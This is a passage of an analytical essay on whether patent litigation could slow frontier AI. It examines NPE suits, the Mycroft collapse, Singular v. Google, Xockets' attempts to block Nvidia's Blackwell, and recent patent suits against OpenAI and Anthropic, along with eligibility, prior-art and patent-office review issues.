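In the closest study of whether lawsuits drive researchers away, inventors at sued companies were more likely to stay. Tadikonda (2020), in *Essays on Intellectual Property Litigation*, followed inventors at companies sued between 2000 and 2015 and matched each with five inventors who had been patenting for as long. After the suit, inventors at the sued companies were 3% less likely than the matched inventors to change employers. They were also 6% less likely to work with new collaborators, and more likely to return to people they already knew.

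Tadikonda suggests that rivals avoid inventors whose work is under legal scrutiny, and that the sued company wants to keep them as witnesses. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also identifies an inventor's employer from patents, so someone who left and stopped patenting wouldn't be counted as having moved.

A bigger problem for an activist is that the study covers a different kind of lawsuit. Tadikonda kept only cases in which the defendant owned the disputed patents, such as when a rival challenges a company's patent. In an NPE suit, the plaintiff owns the patent and claims that the defendant's product infringes it. An engineer whose own patent is challenged may react differently from one whose employer is accused of infringement. The study also doesn't single out large companies or measure whether job applicants avoid companies that are being sued.

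According to Kiebzak and colleagues' summary of Chien's findings, 40% of small companies that had received a demand reported a "significant operational impact", which could mean delaying hiring, changing a product or closing a business line.

### Mycroft AI

Mycroft AI, a start-up in Kansas City, Missouri, made an open-source voice assistant for people who didn't want Amazon or Google listening to them. *Mycroft AI’s Legal War Against a ‘Patent Troll’ Heats Up* (2020) recounts that in December 2019, lawyers for Voice Tech, a Texas company, wrote that Mycroft was infringing two of its patents. The patents covered using voice commands on a mobile device to control a computer remotely. Mycroft refused to pay, and Voice Tech sued in early 2020. Missouri had passed its own law against bad-faith demands in 2014, but it did not prevent the lawsuit.

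The dispute soon spread beyond the patents. Voice Tech's side accused Mycroft of inciting death threats. According to the digital rights group EFF, Voice Tech also demanded that Mycroft edit a post about the case on its own forum and remove a link to a news article.

Mycroft laid off most of its staff at the end of November 2022. A few months later it had one developer and one lawyer left, and its chief executive told investors to write their investment down to zero (Lewis, in *Mycroft Winding Down Operations*). Joshua Montgomery, the founder, said the litigation was the largest expense he had been unable to predict, at a cost of about a million dollars. Voice Tech had dropped its suit by then. *Another startup bites the dust, courtesy of patent trolls* (Patent Progress, 2024) reports that the patent office's appeals board found several of Voice Tech's patent claims invalid, and that the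 Federal Circuit upheld that finding in 2024. Patent Progress is published by CCIA, the lobby group that funded Kiebzak and colleagues.

Mycroft had serious problems apart from the lawsuit. Parts for its second smart speaker, the Mark II, cost $300 instead of the planned $99, according to Slashdot's *Creator of Linux Virtual Assistant Blames 'Patent Troll' For Project's Death*. Molds for the case cost another $100,000. The company had raised about $394,000 from 2,245 backers on Kickstarter. If it owed each of them one speaker, parts and molds alone would have cost about $774,000, nearly twice what they had paid. Mycroft also struggled to find hardware partners, according to TechHQ's *Mycroft voice assistant falls foul of patent trolls*. The online services it expected to bring in revenue were still only planned.

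The trial under way when Mycroft laid off its staff was a racketeering case, not a patent case. Voice Tech's lawyers had sued the company separately, alleging that it was behind a campaign of harassment and hacking against them.

A million dollars would have covered the $380,000 shortfall on the speakers and left enough to pay perhaps four engineers for a year. So the litigation probably made Mycroft fail sooner, but a company selling hardware at a loss against Amazon and Google might well have failed anyway.

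Fighting a patent suit doesn't always cost a small company so much. SparkFun, which sells electronics to hobbyists, spent $12,645 before an NPE called Altair Logix dropped its case (SparkFun's *A Patent Troll Backs Off*). Mycroft's plaintiff kept going much longer, as an activist with a large fund presumably would.

### Why a broad campaign could help the largest labs

Kiebzak and colleagues use an estimate that an NPE suit costs a company with less than $1 billion in revenue $1.75 million on average, including any settlement. For larger companies the figure is $8.79 million, about five times as much, but their revenue can be hundreds of times larger.

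Dayani's results suggest that large companies may even gain from the threat of patent demands, because it helps them cheaply buy start-ups that can't afford a patent fight. After states passed their laws, the number of independent technology companies that sold themselves fell by 8.3%, and those that did sell got better prices relative to their assets. Sales of subsidiaries, which already had a rich parent company to protect them, did not change. The stock market also reacted less favorably to purchases, by about $29 million for a typical public buyer.

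The price result rests on only 461 technology deals, because most private sales don't disclose enough information. The number of small companies sold fell about as much outside technology as within it, which is odd if NPEs mainly threaten technology companies. MPHJ's letters may help explain this, since they were about scanning documents to email and went to all kinds of offices.

Dayani also found that public technology companies spent more on research after the laws passed, apparently because buying start-ups had become less attractive. If more patent threats had the opposite effect, a large lab might spend less on its own research but get much of the same work done by buying struggling start-ups, so lawsuits might not slow research much.

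An activist who sued only the frontier labs could avoid some of this, but not all of it, because patent suits also hurt companies that nobody has sued. Smith School of Business' *Patent trolls are worse than you think* describes a study of suits from 2000 to 2017, which found that the damage spread to companies with similar technology. If an activist won a case against OpenAI over a training method, every start-up using that method would have to worry about being sued next, and so would its investors.

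Someone who wants to slow AI might not mind having fewer start-ups, because a handful of labs might find it easier to agree on a slowdown and a government would have fewer companies to supervise. This could be right, but only with an agreement or a law, and the lawsuits would do nothing to bring one about. Without one, the largest labs would have less competition for researchers, chips and investors' money, and could well move faster.

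### How legislators respond

In less than five years, about two thirds of the states passed laws to protect local businesses from bad-faith patent demands. These laws would hardly affect a careful activist. An activist who invented the patented method, compared the patent's claims with the lab's product and explained the infringement in detail would show few of the signs of bad faith listed in Vermont's law. A $250,000 bond would be a small expense for a campaign with hundreds of millions of dollars. The laws also protect only companies located in the state, so they would do little for a San Francisco lab if California has no such law.

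Because federal law limits what states can do, the labs would probably turn to Congress, which has a mixed record on the issue. Dayani lists seven bills against abusive patent demands and suits, none of which had become law. Small businesses made a sympathetic case, but other industries value strong patents and fought the broader bills.

Banks did better by asking for something narrower. After patent owners sued dozens of them over methods such as processing images of checks, Congress included a special procedure for challenging patents on financial methods in its 2011 patent reform. From 2012 to 2020, a bank that had been sued could use it to argue at the patent office that a patent claimed an abstract idea, an argument that inter partes review does not allow. AI labs could ask for a similar procedure for patents on training methods. They would have a better argument than the banks did if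 the plaintiff had publicly said it wanted to stop American AI development.

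## Patent suits over AI chips at Google and Nvidia

Unlike training methods, AI chips are physical products that their makers describe in technical publications and sell or rent to customers around the world. Only a few companies design the chips that frontier labs depend on, so one court order could hold up several labs at once. In theory, this makes chips the best target for anyone who wants to slow AI with patents. Two small companies have already sued over AI chips, though for money. Singular Computing sued Google in 2019, and Xockets sued Nvidia and Microsoft in 2024.

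### Singular's rough arithmetic

Joseph Bates, a computer scientist in Massachusetts, founded Singular around the idea of a computer that tolerates small errors in its arithmetic. Its patents date to a 2009 filing and describe machines that perform large numbers of low-precision calculations, as AleksandarK explains in *Google Faces Potential Billion-Dollar Damages in TPU Patent Dispute*.

An ordinary processor keeps about seven significant digits when it multiplies, but a neural network can often work with two or three. Multiplying 3.14159 by 2.71828 gives 8.5397, while 3.14 times 2.72 gives 8.5408, which is off by about 0.01%. The network adds up thousands of such products, and many of the errors cancel out. The area of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so a circuit that handles a third as many digits takes up about a ninth of the space, and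 many more fit on a chip.

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips it designs for AI, also multiply at low precision. Singular's complaint said Bates had shared the idea with Google between 2010 and 2014. Google introduced its first TPU in 2016, and Singular alleged that the second and third versions, from 2017 and 2018, infringed its patents, according to Silicon UK's *Google Settles AI Chip Patent Lawsuit With Singular*. When the trial opened on January 9, 2024, jurors heard about an internal email in which Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, wrote favorably about Bates's ideas. Google's lawyers replied that the engineers who designed the chips had never met Bates. A company can infringe a patent without any contact with the inventor, so this reply mattered mainly to whether Google had infringed knowingly, which would allow a judge to triple the damages.

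Singular sought $1.67 billion from Google (Insurance Journal, 2024). If Google thought it had a 20% chance of losing the full amount, its expected damages were $334 million. Unlike in a nuisance suit, a few million dollars in legal costs hardly affected what it should pay to settle.

Google had also challenged the patents at the patent office. It then appealed to the Federal Circuit, so the office must have upheld at least some of Singular's claims. The appeal lasted 637 days and ended without a ruling on the patents' validity, according to PatSnap's *Google LLC vs. Singular Computing*. Google therefore had to face a jury before that question was settled.

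Google and Singular Computing settled on January 24, after two weeks of trial and just before closing arguments, as Dowling (2024) reports in *Google Settles Trial Over $1.6B AI Patent Claim*. The jury therefore never reached a verdict. Singular Computing's *Singular and Google Settle* (2024) confirms that Google took a license. Neither side disclosed the price, and Google still denied infringing.

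### The chips Google released in the meantime

Singular filed its complaint on December 20, 2019, and the case settled a little over four years later. Google kept releasing new TPUs throughout.

| Date | The case | Google's TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 and May 2018 | | Google announces v2 and v3 |
| December 2019 | Singular sues over v2 and v3 | v3 is the newest version |
| May 2021 | | Google announces v4 |
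| June 2022 | Google's appeal over the patents begins | |
| August and December 2023 | | Google releases v5e and v5p |
| January 2024 | Trial and settlement | |
| May 2024 | | Google announces the sixth generation, Trillium |

By the time of the trial, the accused chips were five to seven years old and Google had released two newer generations. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had increased its research spending from $26 billion in 2019 to $45 billion in 2023. At the 2023 rate, Singular's entire $1.67 billion claim equaled about two weeks of research spending. Nobody outside Google knows whether the TPU team lost time to depositions and document searches, but any lost time isn't visible in the release dates.

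The suit didn't stop Google from discussing its chips publicly either. In 2020 its engineers published a detailed account of TPU v2 and v3, the chips Singular said infringed its patents, and in 2023 they published another of v4.

Newer chips might also have been at risk. An injunction can cover later products that differ only trivially from the infringing one. A patent owner can also file a "continuation", which adds new claims based on the original description and keeps the original filing date, until the patent office grants the last pending application in the family. Singular had brought a second suit against Google over six more patents, but dropped it after 78 days, before Google had answered (PatSnap's *Singular Computing v. Google*). Those six patents appear to come from this kind of family.

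An activist could use continuations to keep up with a fast-moving industry, writing new claims to cover what a chip maker had just released. The original description has to support those claims, though, and they expire with the rest of the patent family, around 2030 for a family that began in 2009.

### The attempt to block Blackwell

Xockets sought something more valuable than damages on old chips. The company, founded by engineers in 2012 and based in Temple, Texas, owns patents on data processing units (DPUs). Training a large model requires constantly moving data between thousands of processors. A DPU handles much of that traffic, along with jobs such as encryption, which frees the main processors for arithmetic.

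In September 2024, Xockets accused Nvidia and Microsoft of infringing seven patents, and said Nvidia had taken its technology "knowingly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia, Microsoft Accused of AI Patent Theft, Buyers' Cartel* (2024). The allegedly infringing products were Nvidia's BlueField and ConnectX network devices and its NVLink switches, which connect the processors inside a server rack. Xockets also alleged that the two companies had formed a cartel to avoid paying for its patents, acting through RPX, which negotiates patent licenses for its members. RPX also supplied the litigation data that Cohen and colleagues used.

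Xockets asked for a preliminary injunction against the release of Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of AI systems. Fierce Sensors' *Xockets hits Nvidia, Microsoft in patent lawsuit, creating a cartel* reports that a judge scheduled an expedited hearing for September 19, two weeks after the filing. The hearing was then postponed to October.

Nvidia answered that Xockets had tried for years to sell its patents and found no buyer (MLex's *Nvidia tells US court Xockets' injunction request in antitrust suit invalidated* (2024)). An owner so willing to sell would struggle to pass the eBay test. At the hearing, Judge Leon Schydlower worried about "picking winners", but Wilts (2024) explains in *Effects of injunction against Nvidia, Microsoft, RPX in US antitrust case* that he was concerned about barring Nvidia and Microsoft from using RPX while their competitors still could, not about taking Blackwell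 off the market.

The request was still pending on November 19, 2024, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2024) that took Xockets's side. The judge does not appear to have ruled on it since. Nvidia went ahead with selling Blackwell and reported $11 billion of sales for the quarter that ended in January 2025. Its research spending rose from about $13 billion in that fiscal year to about $18 billion in the next.

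### Two years without a trial

Xockets had hoped for a jury trial in 2025. Instead, the case brought a motion to dismiss the cartel claims, a dispute over the trial date, and requests from Microsoft to leave the case and from Nvidia to move it to California (Law360's *Xockets, Inc. v. NVIDIA Corporation et al*). In September 2025 the court paused the cartel claims until it had resolved the request to move the case (MLex's *Xockets US antitrust claims against NVIDIA, RPX, Microsoft stayed* (2025)).

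Xockets caused some of this itself. In *Xockets' antitrust claims against Microsoft, Nvidia and RPX may fail* (2024), ip fray suspected that Xockets had added the cartel claims mainly to get a particular judge. If so, the plan failed, because that judge sent the case back for reassignment. A suit over patents alone would have given the defendants less to argue about, though they could still have asked for a different court.

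Microsoft (2024) asked the court to let Nvidia defend the accused products first, arguing that it had only bought them from Nvidia. This request matters most for a campaign against AI labs. Judges often agree when the supplier is the only source of the product and the customer promises to accept the result. If the patent owner then collects full damages from the supplier, it can't collect again from the customer for using the same products.

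OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly customers too, since they buy or rent their chips. If a plaintiff sued them over Nvidia's hardware, the court would probably put those cases on hold while Nvidia's lawyers and engineers handled the defense. The labs' researchers would lose almost no time. A chip suit would therefore have to slow the labs by cutting off their chip supply, rather than by taking up their staff's time as a suit over training methods could.

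### Trying to stop the chips at the border

In May 2026, Xockets took five of its patents to the International Trade Commission, where it doesn't have to pass the eBay test. The commission opened an investigation on June 9. USITC's *Notice of Institution of Investigation* (2026) names Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and two Amazon subsidiaries. The investigation covers "rack-scale GPU computing systems" whose network switches perform some of the computing. That description isn't limited to Blackwell, so it could also include newer systems.

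In July, the Texas judge paused both the patent and the cartel claims while the commission investigates, according to MLex's *Xockets patent, antitrust suit against Microsoft, others stayed during USITC case* (2026). Twenty-seven months after Xockets sued, the federal case has no trial date, and the request to block Nvidia's systems has moved to the commission.

The import case is the more serious threat. In September 2026 the commission gave itself 20 months to finish another investigation (USITC (2026)). If the Xockets case takes as long, a decision will come in early 2028. The US Trade Representative then has 60 days to cancel any ban on policy grounds (USITC (2026)). In 2013 the Obama administration cancelled a ban that Samsung had won on some older iPhones and iPads. A government that wants to stay ahead of China in AI would have a much stronger reason to cancel a ban on Nvidia's servers.

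The commission banned some Apple watches after ruling that their blood-oxygen sensor infringed patents owned by Masimo, a medical device company. The ban encouraged Robert Cote, a Xockets board member, who told Fortune (2024) it showed that an order can "shut down even a company as powerful as Apple". Apple stopped US sales of two models for a few days, won a temporary reprieve, and then sold the watches with the feature switched off. Nvidia might similarly turn off the computing inside its switches and leave that work to the main processors. This would make the systems slower, but perhaps not by much.

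An import ban would also leave a lot of computing power unaffected. Servers already running in the United States would keep running, and labs could put new ones in data centers abroad. The order Xockets wants would apply only to the companies it named, which don't include Google, so labs that train on TPUs would gain an advantage over those that rely on Nvidia. A ban would also encourage companies to build the hardware in the United States, where an import order wouldn't apply.

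Memory could be a tighter bottleneck. AI processors from Nvidia, Google and others need high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it. The commission is also investigating a complaint from Netlist, a small California patent holder, that could block imports of this memory (Hsiao (2026), in *As Trump pushes chips onshore, Netlist's ITC memory bid could keep Samsung*). An order that kept out a large share of the supply would affect every lab. But Netlist wants payment, which the buyers could easily afford.

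The commission has acted against AI hardware before. In February 2025 it banned unlicensed imports of certain power modules for AI servers that infringed patents owned by Vicor, an American manufacturer. Spending on AI data centers still grew enormously that year.

### Thirteen doublings

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Over the life of a lawsuit, it would grow by

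Growth = 2^(length of the case in months ÷ doubling time in months)

| Case | Length | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years, about as long as Singular's case | 48 months | 13.3 doublings, or about 10,000 times | 6.9 doublings, or about 120 times |
| Xockets's suit so far | 27 months | 7.5 doublings, or about 180 times | 3.9 doublings, or about 14 times |
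| A 20-month import investigation | 20 months | 5.6 doublings, or about 47 times | 2.9 doublings, or about 7 times |

At the faster pace, if AI models could do one-hour tasks when the suit was filed, they could do tasks of about 10,000 hours, or five working years, by the time it settled.

This table is only an illustration, partly because of its last column. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, gives seven months as METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time, and it expected the faster pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. Nearly all of Singular's case took place before the speed-up, so AI did not go through 13 doublings while Google was in court. Nobody knows whether the current pace will last another four years, and a small change in the doubling time makes a large difference over that period.

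The measure is also narrow. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. A model that handles tasks 10,000 times as long isn't 10,000 times as useful or as dangerous. A suit can also have an effect before it ends. If the Texas court had granted the injunction Xockets sought in October 2024, it would have taken effect against Nvidia about six weeks into the suit, less than half the time task length takes to double.

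Revenue is a cruder measure, but it requires no projection. In the first three months of 2026, the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI went from docket entry 1,082 to 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition. Over the same three months, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Wilf-Townsend (2026) makes this comparison in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* and argues that delay favors the companies, because judges become reluctant to rule against an industry once much of the economy depends on it. Xockets could face the same reluctance. Blocking Blackwell in 2024 would have delayed a product that was only starting to ship, while a ban in 2028 would affect systems that many American businesses use every day.

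## Patent suits against OpenAI and Anthropic

The chip cases affect most frontier labs only through their suppliers. Since October 2025, patent owners have also sued OpenAI and Anthropic directly, over features ranging from AI-generated video to the attention step inside the labs' models. None of these plaintiffs is known to want to slow AI, but an activist would face the same obstacles, starting with the difficulty of proving what happens on a lab's servers.

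| Suit | Filed | Patents | Accused products | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITII v. OpenAI | October 9, 2025, California | Four, on animated messages | Sora | Dismissed on May 8, 2026 |
| University of Tennessee Research Foundation v. Anthropic | July 20, 2026, Delaware | Two, on brain-inspired neural networks | Anthropic's AI systems, including Claude Code | Pending |
| Many Worlds 2T Innovations v. OpenAI | August 31, 2026, Texas | Five, on search, recommendations and text generation | ChatGPT and its search and memory features | Pending |
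| Flinn AI Technologies v. OpenAI and v. Anthropic (two suits) | November 12, 2026, Delaware | The same five in both suits, on attention and related methods | Language models, memory, search and coding agents | Pending |

### The suit OpenAI has already won

MITII, a California company, alleged that Sora, OpenAI's app that turns written descriptions into video, infringes four patents on the animated delivery of electronic messages (summarized in ExParte's *Mitii Inc v. Openai Global LLC*). PatSnap's *MITII v. OpenAI* reproduces a representative claim, in which someone writes a message and picks "a well-known animation character", and a server converts the message into speech.

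The judge found that the patents covered an abstract idea and lacked an inventive concept, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). The judge dismissed the suit with prejudice, so MITII can't sue OpenAI over the same claims again. MITII won no money or injunction.

MITII's suit against OpenAI lasted seven months, counting from October 9, 2025, when the docket in GreyB's *MITII, Inc. v. OpenAI Global, LLC* begins. PatSnap lists 119 days because it counts only the time after the case moved to Northern California in January 2026. OpenAI used about two of the seven months to get more time to respond and to arrange the move with MITII. The day after the first extension ran out, MITII unsuccessfully asked the court to declare OpenAI in default.

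Under a 1971 Supreme Court decision, a patent owner that had a fair chance to defend its patent and lost generally can't assert the same claims against anyone else. PatSnap's warning that MITII could still use the patents against other companies is therefore probably too cautious. An activist who sued one lab with a weak patent could likewise lose the ability to use it against the others.

### The suits still in court

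The University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a nonprofit that licenses the university's inventions, is suing Anthropic for damages and an order blocking it from infringing the foundation's patents, according to Blake Brittain of Reuters. GreyB's *University of Tennessee Research Foundation v. Anthropic PBC* lists the patents as 10,019,470 and 10,095,718. They come from research on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way brain cells work. *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents* (Ritti, 2026) describes them as widely cited but never used in a lawsuit before.

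The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents* reports that the foundation singles out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, citing its systems for scheduling background work and consolidating memories. The university's lab is known for spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses whose timing carries information. Transformers don't use such pulses. The foundation will need either a judge who reads its claims broadly enough to cover ordinary software that organizes an agent's notes, or evidence that Anthropic uses something closer to the lab's designs.

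At least one earlier patent case named Anthropic, although Reuters thought this suit was the first. GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP* lists an October 2025 case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

Many Worlds has the longest list of accused features: ChatGPT's memory, shopping research, deep research, projects and search, and the file-search tools OpenAI sells to developers. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* reports that Many Worlds wants royalties on past and future use, extra damages for willful infringement, and an injunction.

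Many Worlds sued OpenAI in Marshall, Texas, where Judge Gilstrap sits. Since 2017, patent owners have usually been able to sue an American company only in the state where it is incorporated, or in a district where it infringes and has a regular place of business. Many Worlds points to a data-center campus in Denton County, in the same district as Marshall, with about 394 megawatts of computing capacity, part of which is allegedly reserved for OpenAI. According to IPWatchdog, this would be enough to sue there if true. But in 2020 the Federal Circuit held that Google's servers in another company's Texas facility were not a regular place of business, because no employee or agent of Google regularly worked there. OpenAI could make the same argument unless its own employees or agents regularly work on the campus. If Many Worlds wins on venue, every data center a lab builds could give plaintiffs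 another court to choose from.

Flinn's two suits come closest to the core of the technology. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* confirms the one against Anthropic. The fullest account of both is Hetzscholdt's *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), though ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, wrote it from the complaints. Flinn alleges that the labs willfully infringed five patents, all issued in 2025, in transformer training, reasoning, memory, search, coding agents and image processing. The patents have 1,080 claims in total, but judges usually make plaintiffs narrow such a list to a few dozen at most before trial.

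The Many Worlds and Flinn suits probably trace back to the same people. Steven Flinn and Naomi Moneypenny invented the technology in the Flinn patents, and Manyworlds Inc. owned one of their earlier applications, *Iterative Attention-based Neural Network Training and Processing* (Flinn and Moneypenny, 2024). The patents in both suits also deal with inferring what users want from their behavior. If the inventors are the same, OpenAI is facing two suits from one source, in two courts, over ten patents.

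### Proving what a lab's servers do

A plaintiff has to show that the defendant carries out every element of at least one patent claim. One of the patents Many Worlds asserts, number 12,299,603, covers vector-based search, which lets a chatbot find relevant passages in a large collection of documents.

A neural network first turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then turns the user's question into a vector of the same length. The system scores each passage by the angle between the two:

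Cosine similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. Suppose the question is (0.6, 0.8), passage A is (0.8, 0.6) and passage B is (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the score is just 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for A, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 for B, and the system returns A. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

IPWatchdog summarizes the infringement theory in five steps. OpenAI has published quite a lot about these steps because developers need instructions to use its file-search tool.

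| Step | Public evidence | What Many Worlds would need from discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Turn stored content into vectors with a neural network | OpenAI's developer guides describe splitting files into passages and converting them | Whether ChatGPT's memory works like the developer tool |
| Turn the user's query into a vector in the same space | The guides describe this too, but the tool rewrites queries first | What text the system converts, and how far it departs from the user's words |
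| Compare the query with the stored vectors by cosine similarity | OpenAI recommends cosine similarity to developers | The formula in the live system, and whether it skips most of the stored vectors to save time |
| Select the highest-scoring vectors | Developers can set a minimum score and a maximum number of results | How keyword matching and a second round of ranking change the selection |
| Return the matching content | Users can see it in answers and citations | How often this happens on US servers, which affects damages |

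OpenAI could dispute the middle rows. If a model rewrites "can I send this back?" as "return policy for shoes", OpenAI could say that it never converts the user's query. If a second model reorders the results, the system may return passages that did not have the highest similarity scores. Whether these differences matter depends on how the judge interprets the claim's wording.

Many Worlds already has enough to start a suit. Under a 2021 Federal Circuit ruling, a patent plaintiff doesn't have to prove its case in the complaint, but it can't just repeat the patent claim and assert that the product meets every element. Developer guides supply the facts that make an accusation plausible. There are no such guides for a method used only inside a lab's training runs, so the plaintiff has to rely on research papers, job advertisements, former employees or whatever can be inferred from the finished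 model.

A patent with "attention" in its title doesn't necessarily cover every transformer. The first claim of Flinn and Moneypenny's 2025 patent in the attention family requires a neural network that its maker trained by having the hardware prioritize "a training plurality of attentions". Both labs acknowledge using transformers in at least some models, which probably makes it plausible that they meet this requirement. But the claim also requires the system to build vectors of a user's preferences from past behavior, compare them with vectors of available content, and send the user something based on the best matches. A chatbot that answers a question without consulting the user's history wouldn't infringe this claim, even if it uses attention. Other claims in the family may be broader.

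Once discovery begins, the plaintiff's experts can usually see the defendant's source code. Patent rules in Northern California and East Texas require defendants to hand over code or documents that show how the accused features work. Source code is harder to get in cases outside patent law. In January 2026, a Texas magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI produce its source code to Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, which were challenging ChatGPT's integration into Apple products (Mealey's, *Federal Magistrate Judge Denies Musk X Entities Access To OpenAI Source Code* (2026)).

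The experts typically read the code on a computer with no internet connection and can print only a limited number of pages. Northern California's model protective order also bars people who have seen the other side's most sensitive technical material from drafting patent claims in the same field until two years after the case ends. An activist's lawyers therefore couldn't read a lab's training code in one suit and then write new claims to cover it for the next.

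### Eligibility after Recentive

OpenAI beat MITII with an eligibility challenge, and IPWatchdog considers another one "virtually guaranteed" in the Many Worlds case. In such a challenge, the judge first asks whether the patent claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the judge looks for an inventive concept, something beyond routine computing that turns the idea into a patentable application.

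The most important recent ruling for AI is *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025). Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programs local television stations should show. It admitted that the machine-learning techniques were not new, but argued that this use of them was new and that its models kept improving as they received new data. The Federal Circuit answered that retraining on new data is a normal part of machine learning, and that applying generic techniques in a new setting does not make a claim eligible for a patent.

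This ruling most hurts companies that apply a known kind of model to their own industry. It does less harm to people who improve machine learning itself, as FlashAttention's inventors did. The patent office has also become more receptive to claims on such improvements. In September 2025 it reversed a rejection of a DeepMind application on training a model for new tasks without losing its old skills, though courts don't have to follow the office's view.

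Many Worlds argues that its claims describe specific technical systems, and that even if each step were abstract, their order and combination would be inventive. The vector-search patent looks vulnerable to comparisons with MITII's, since turning text into numbers, comparing them and returning the best match can all sound like mathematics. The best counterargument is that the method makes a computer search better, much as the database in *Enfish* did.

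The wider record of AI patent suits favors defendants. Bloomberg Law's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026), by the patent lawyer Alexis Cohen, counts 53 suits filed in 2025 over patents in the patent office's main machine-learning category. In the vast majority of cases that ended in court, the parties settled, the plaintiff withdrew, or the defendant proved the patents invalid. Patent owners did better before the patent office's appeals board, where they won at least partly in most cases. Cohen infers that eligibility, which the board can't consider in inter partes review, is a bigger problem for these patents than prior art.

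### Prior art and the 2017 transformer paper

*Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, may be useless against the 2025 Flinn patent, even though it is the obvious prior art to use against an attention patent. The Flinn patent comes from an application filed in December 2024, but it claims a priority date in January 2016 through a chain of earlier applications, and some of its material may go back to August 2015.

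Those later applications are continuations and a division, which must rely on the 2016 description. If that description supports the new claims, the transformer paper came out 17 months too late to count against them. If it doesn't, the patent fails because its owner claimed something the inventors had not described. The labs therefore don't need the paper as prior art, but they could still use it to show how transformers differ from what Flinn and Moneypenny had in mind.

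Older research is more promising as prior art. Translation systems used attention in 2014. Salesforce's *New Deep Learning Model Understands and Answers Questions* describes the Dynamic Memory Network, a model whose attention mechanism takes several passes over its input. Its designers first posted a paper on it in June 2015, about six weeks before the earliest Flinn application. The one-year grace period in US law mainly protects inventors from their own publications, so six weeks could be enough. The labs would still have to find every element of an asserted claim in the paper, or show that combining it with other work was obvious.

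Many Worlds has a similar problem with dates. Its patents claim priority from applications filed as early as March 2011, but the vector-search claims may have a later date. Gerard Salton's group at Cornell ranked documents by cosine similarity decades earlier, using vectors based on word counts. In 2007 Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Geoffrey Hinton used a neural network to turn documents into codes, so a search could find documents with similar codes. A 2013 Microsoft paper described neural networks that put queries and documents into the same space and ranked the documents by cosine similarity. That method is very close to the five steps above, and the paper alone might defeat the claims if they aren't entitled to the 2011 date. If they are, the paper is too late and OpenAI would need to combine the older work.

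Plaintiffs in all these cases have to read a patent claim broadly for it to cover a modern AI system, but a broad reading also covers more of the earlier research, which makes the claim easier to invalidate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own patents don't help them defend these suits. PatentVest, a patent research firm, found that none of OpenAI's patents covers a model's architecture.

### A narrower path through the patent office

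Prior art used to be easier to raise at the patent office than in court. On October 17, 2025, the office's director, John Squires, announced that he would personally decide which reviews to open. RPX (2025) reports that the office also proposed a rule restricting reviews for companies that make prior-art arguments in court at the same time. RPX's *Q1 in Review* (2026) reports that in early 2026, Squires said he might refuse review requests from companies linked to foreign governments and would consider a review's effect on American manufacturing.

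As a result, the share of petitions to review patents that the office accepted fell from 50% in the year to September 2025 to 37% in the next two months (Steptoe's *Plaintiff Side Patent Litigation and Shifting Dynamics at the PTAB*). Of the 475 petitions that ended in the last quarter of 2025, the office had refused to review 254, according to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26Q1 Outcome Roundup*. Only 75 ended with the board striking down every claim it ruled on.

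Companies sued by NPEs had the most trouble getting reviews. In the first quarter of 2026, the office opened reviews on 24.6% of challenges to NPEs' patents, compared with 40.5% for operating companies' patents (Bloomberg Law's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* (2026)). NPEs' preference for fast courts may explain part of the gap, because the office often declines a review when a trial is close.

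A frontier lab would probably still file a petition. In the earlier example of a $50 million suit with a 20% chance of losing, a successful challenge halved the risk and saved the defendant an expected $5 million. If the patent office accepts only 24.6% of petitions, and each accepted one halves the risk, the expected saving falls to about $1.2 million, still more than twice the $500,000 cost of a full review. In a $5 million suit, the expected saving would be only about $120,000, so a small company might not file.

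Many defendants have switched to ex parte reexamination, in which anyone can ask the patent office to reconsider a patent in light of earlier publications. It is slower than inter partes review, and the challenger can take little part after making the request, but the office has had less discretion to refuse. Requests for reexamination rose by 157% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while petitions for inter partes review fell by 64%. Squires has since taken steps to curb reexaminations too.

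The timing may favor the labs more than these figures suggest, since discretionary refusals had become much rarer by September 2026. OpenAI has a year from receiving the Many Worlds complaint to file a petition, and both labs have until about November 2027 to challenge Flinn's patents.

### Fewer suits, but more about AI

Better conditions for patent owners have not produced a surge in suits. NPEs filed 469 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law. At that rate they would file about 1,900 in the year, half as many as in 2015. RPX, which counts defendants rather than suits, recorded 495 new NPE defendants in the quarter, 18% fewer than a year earlier but 10% more than the first-quarter average for 2023 to 2025. NPE litigation had risen for two years before this quarter (RPX's *NPE and OpCo Filings Increased for Second Year in a Row*).

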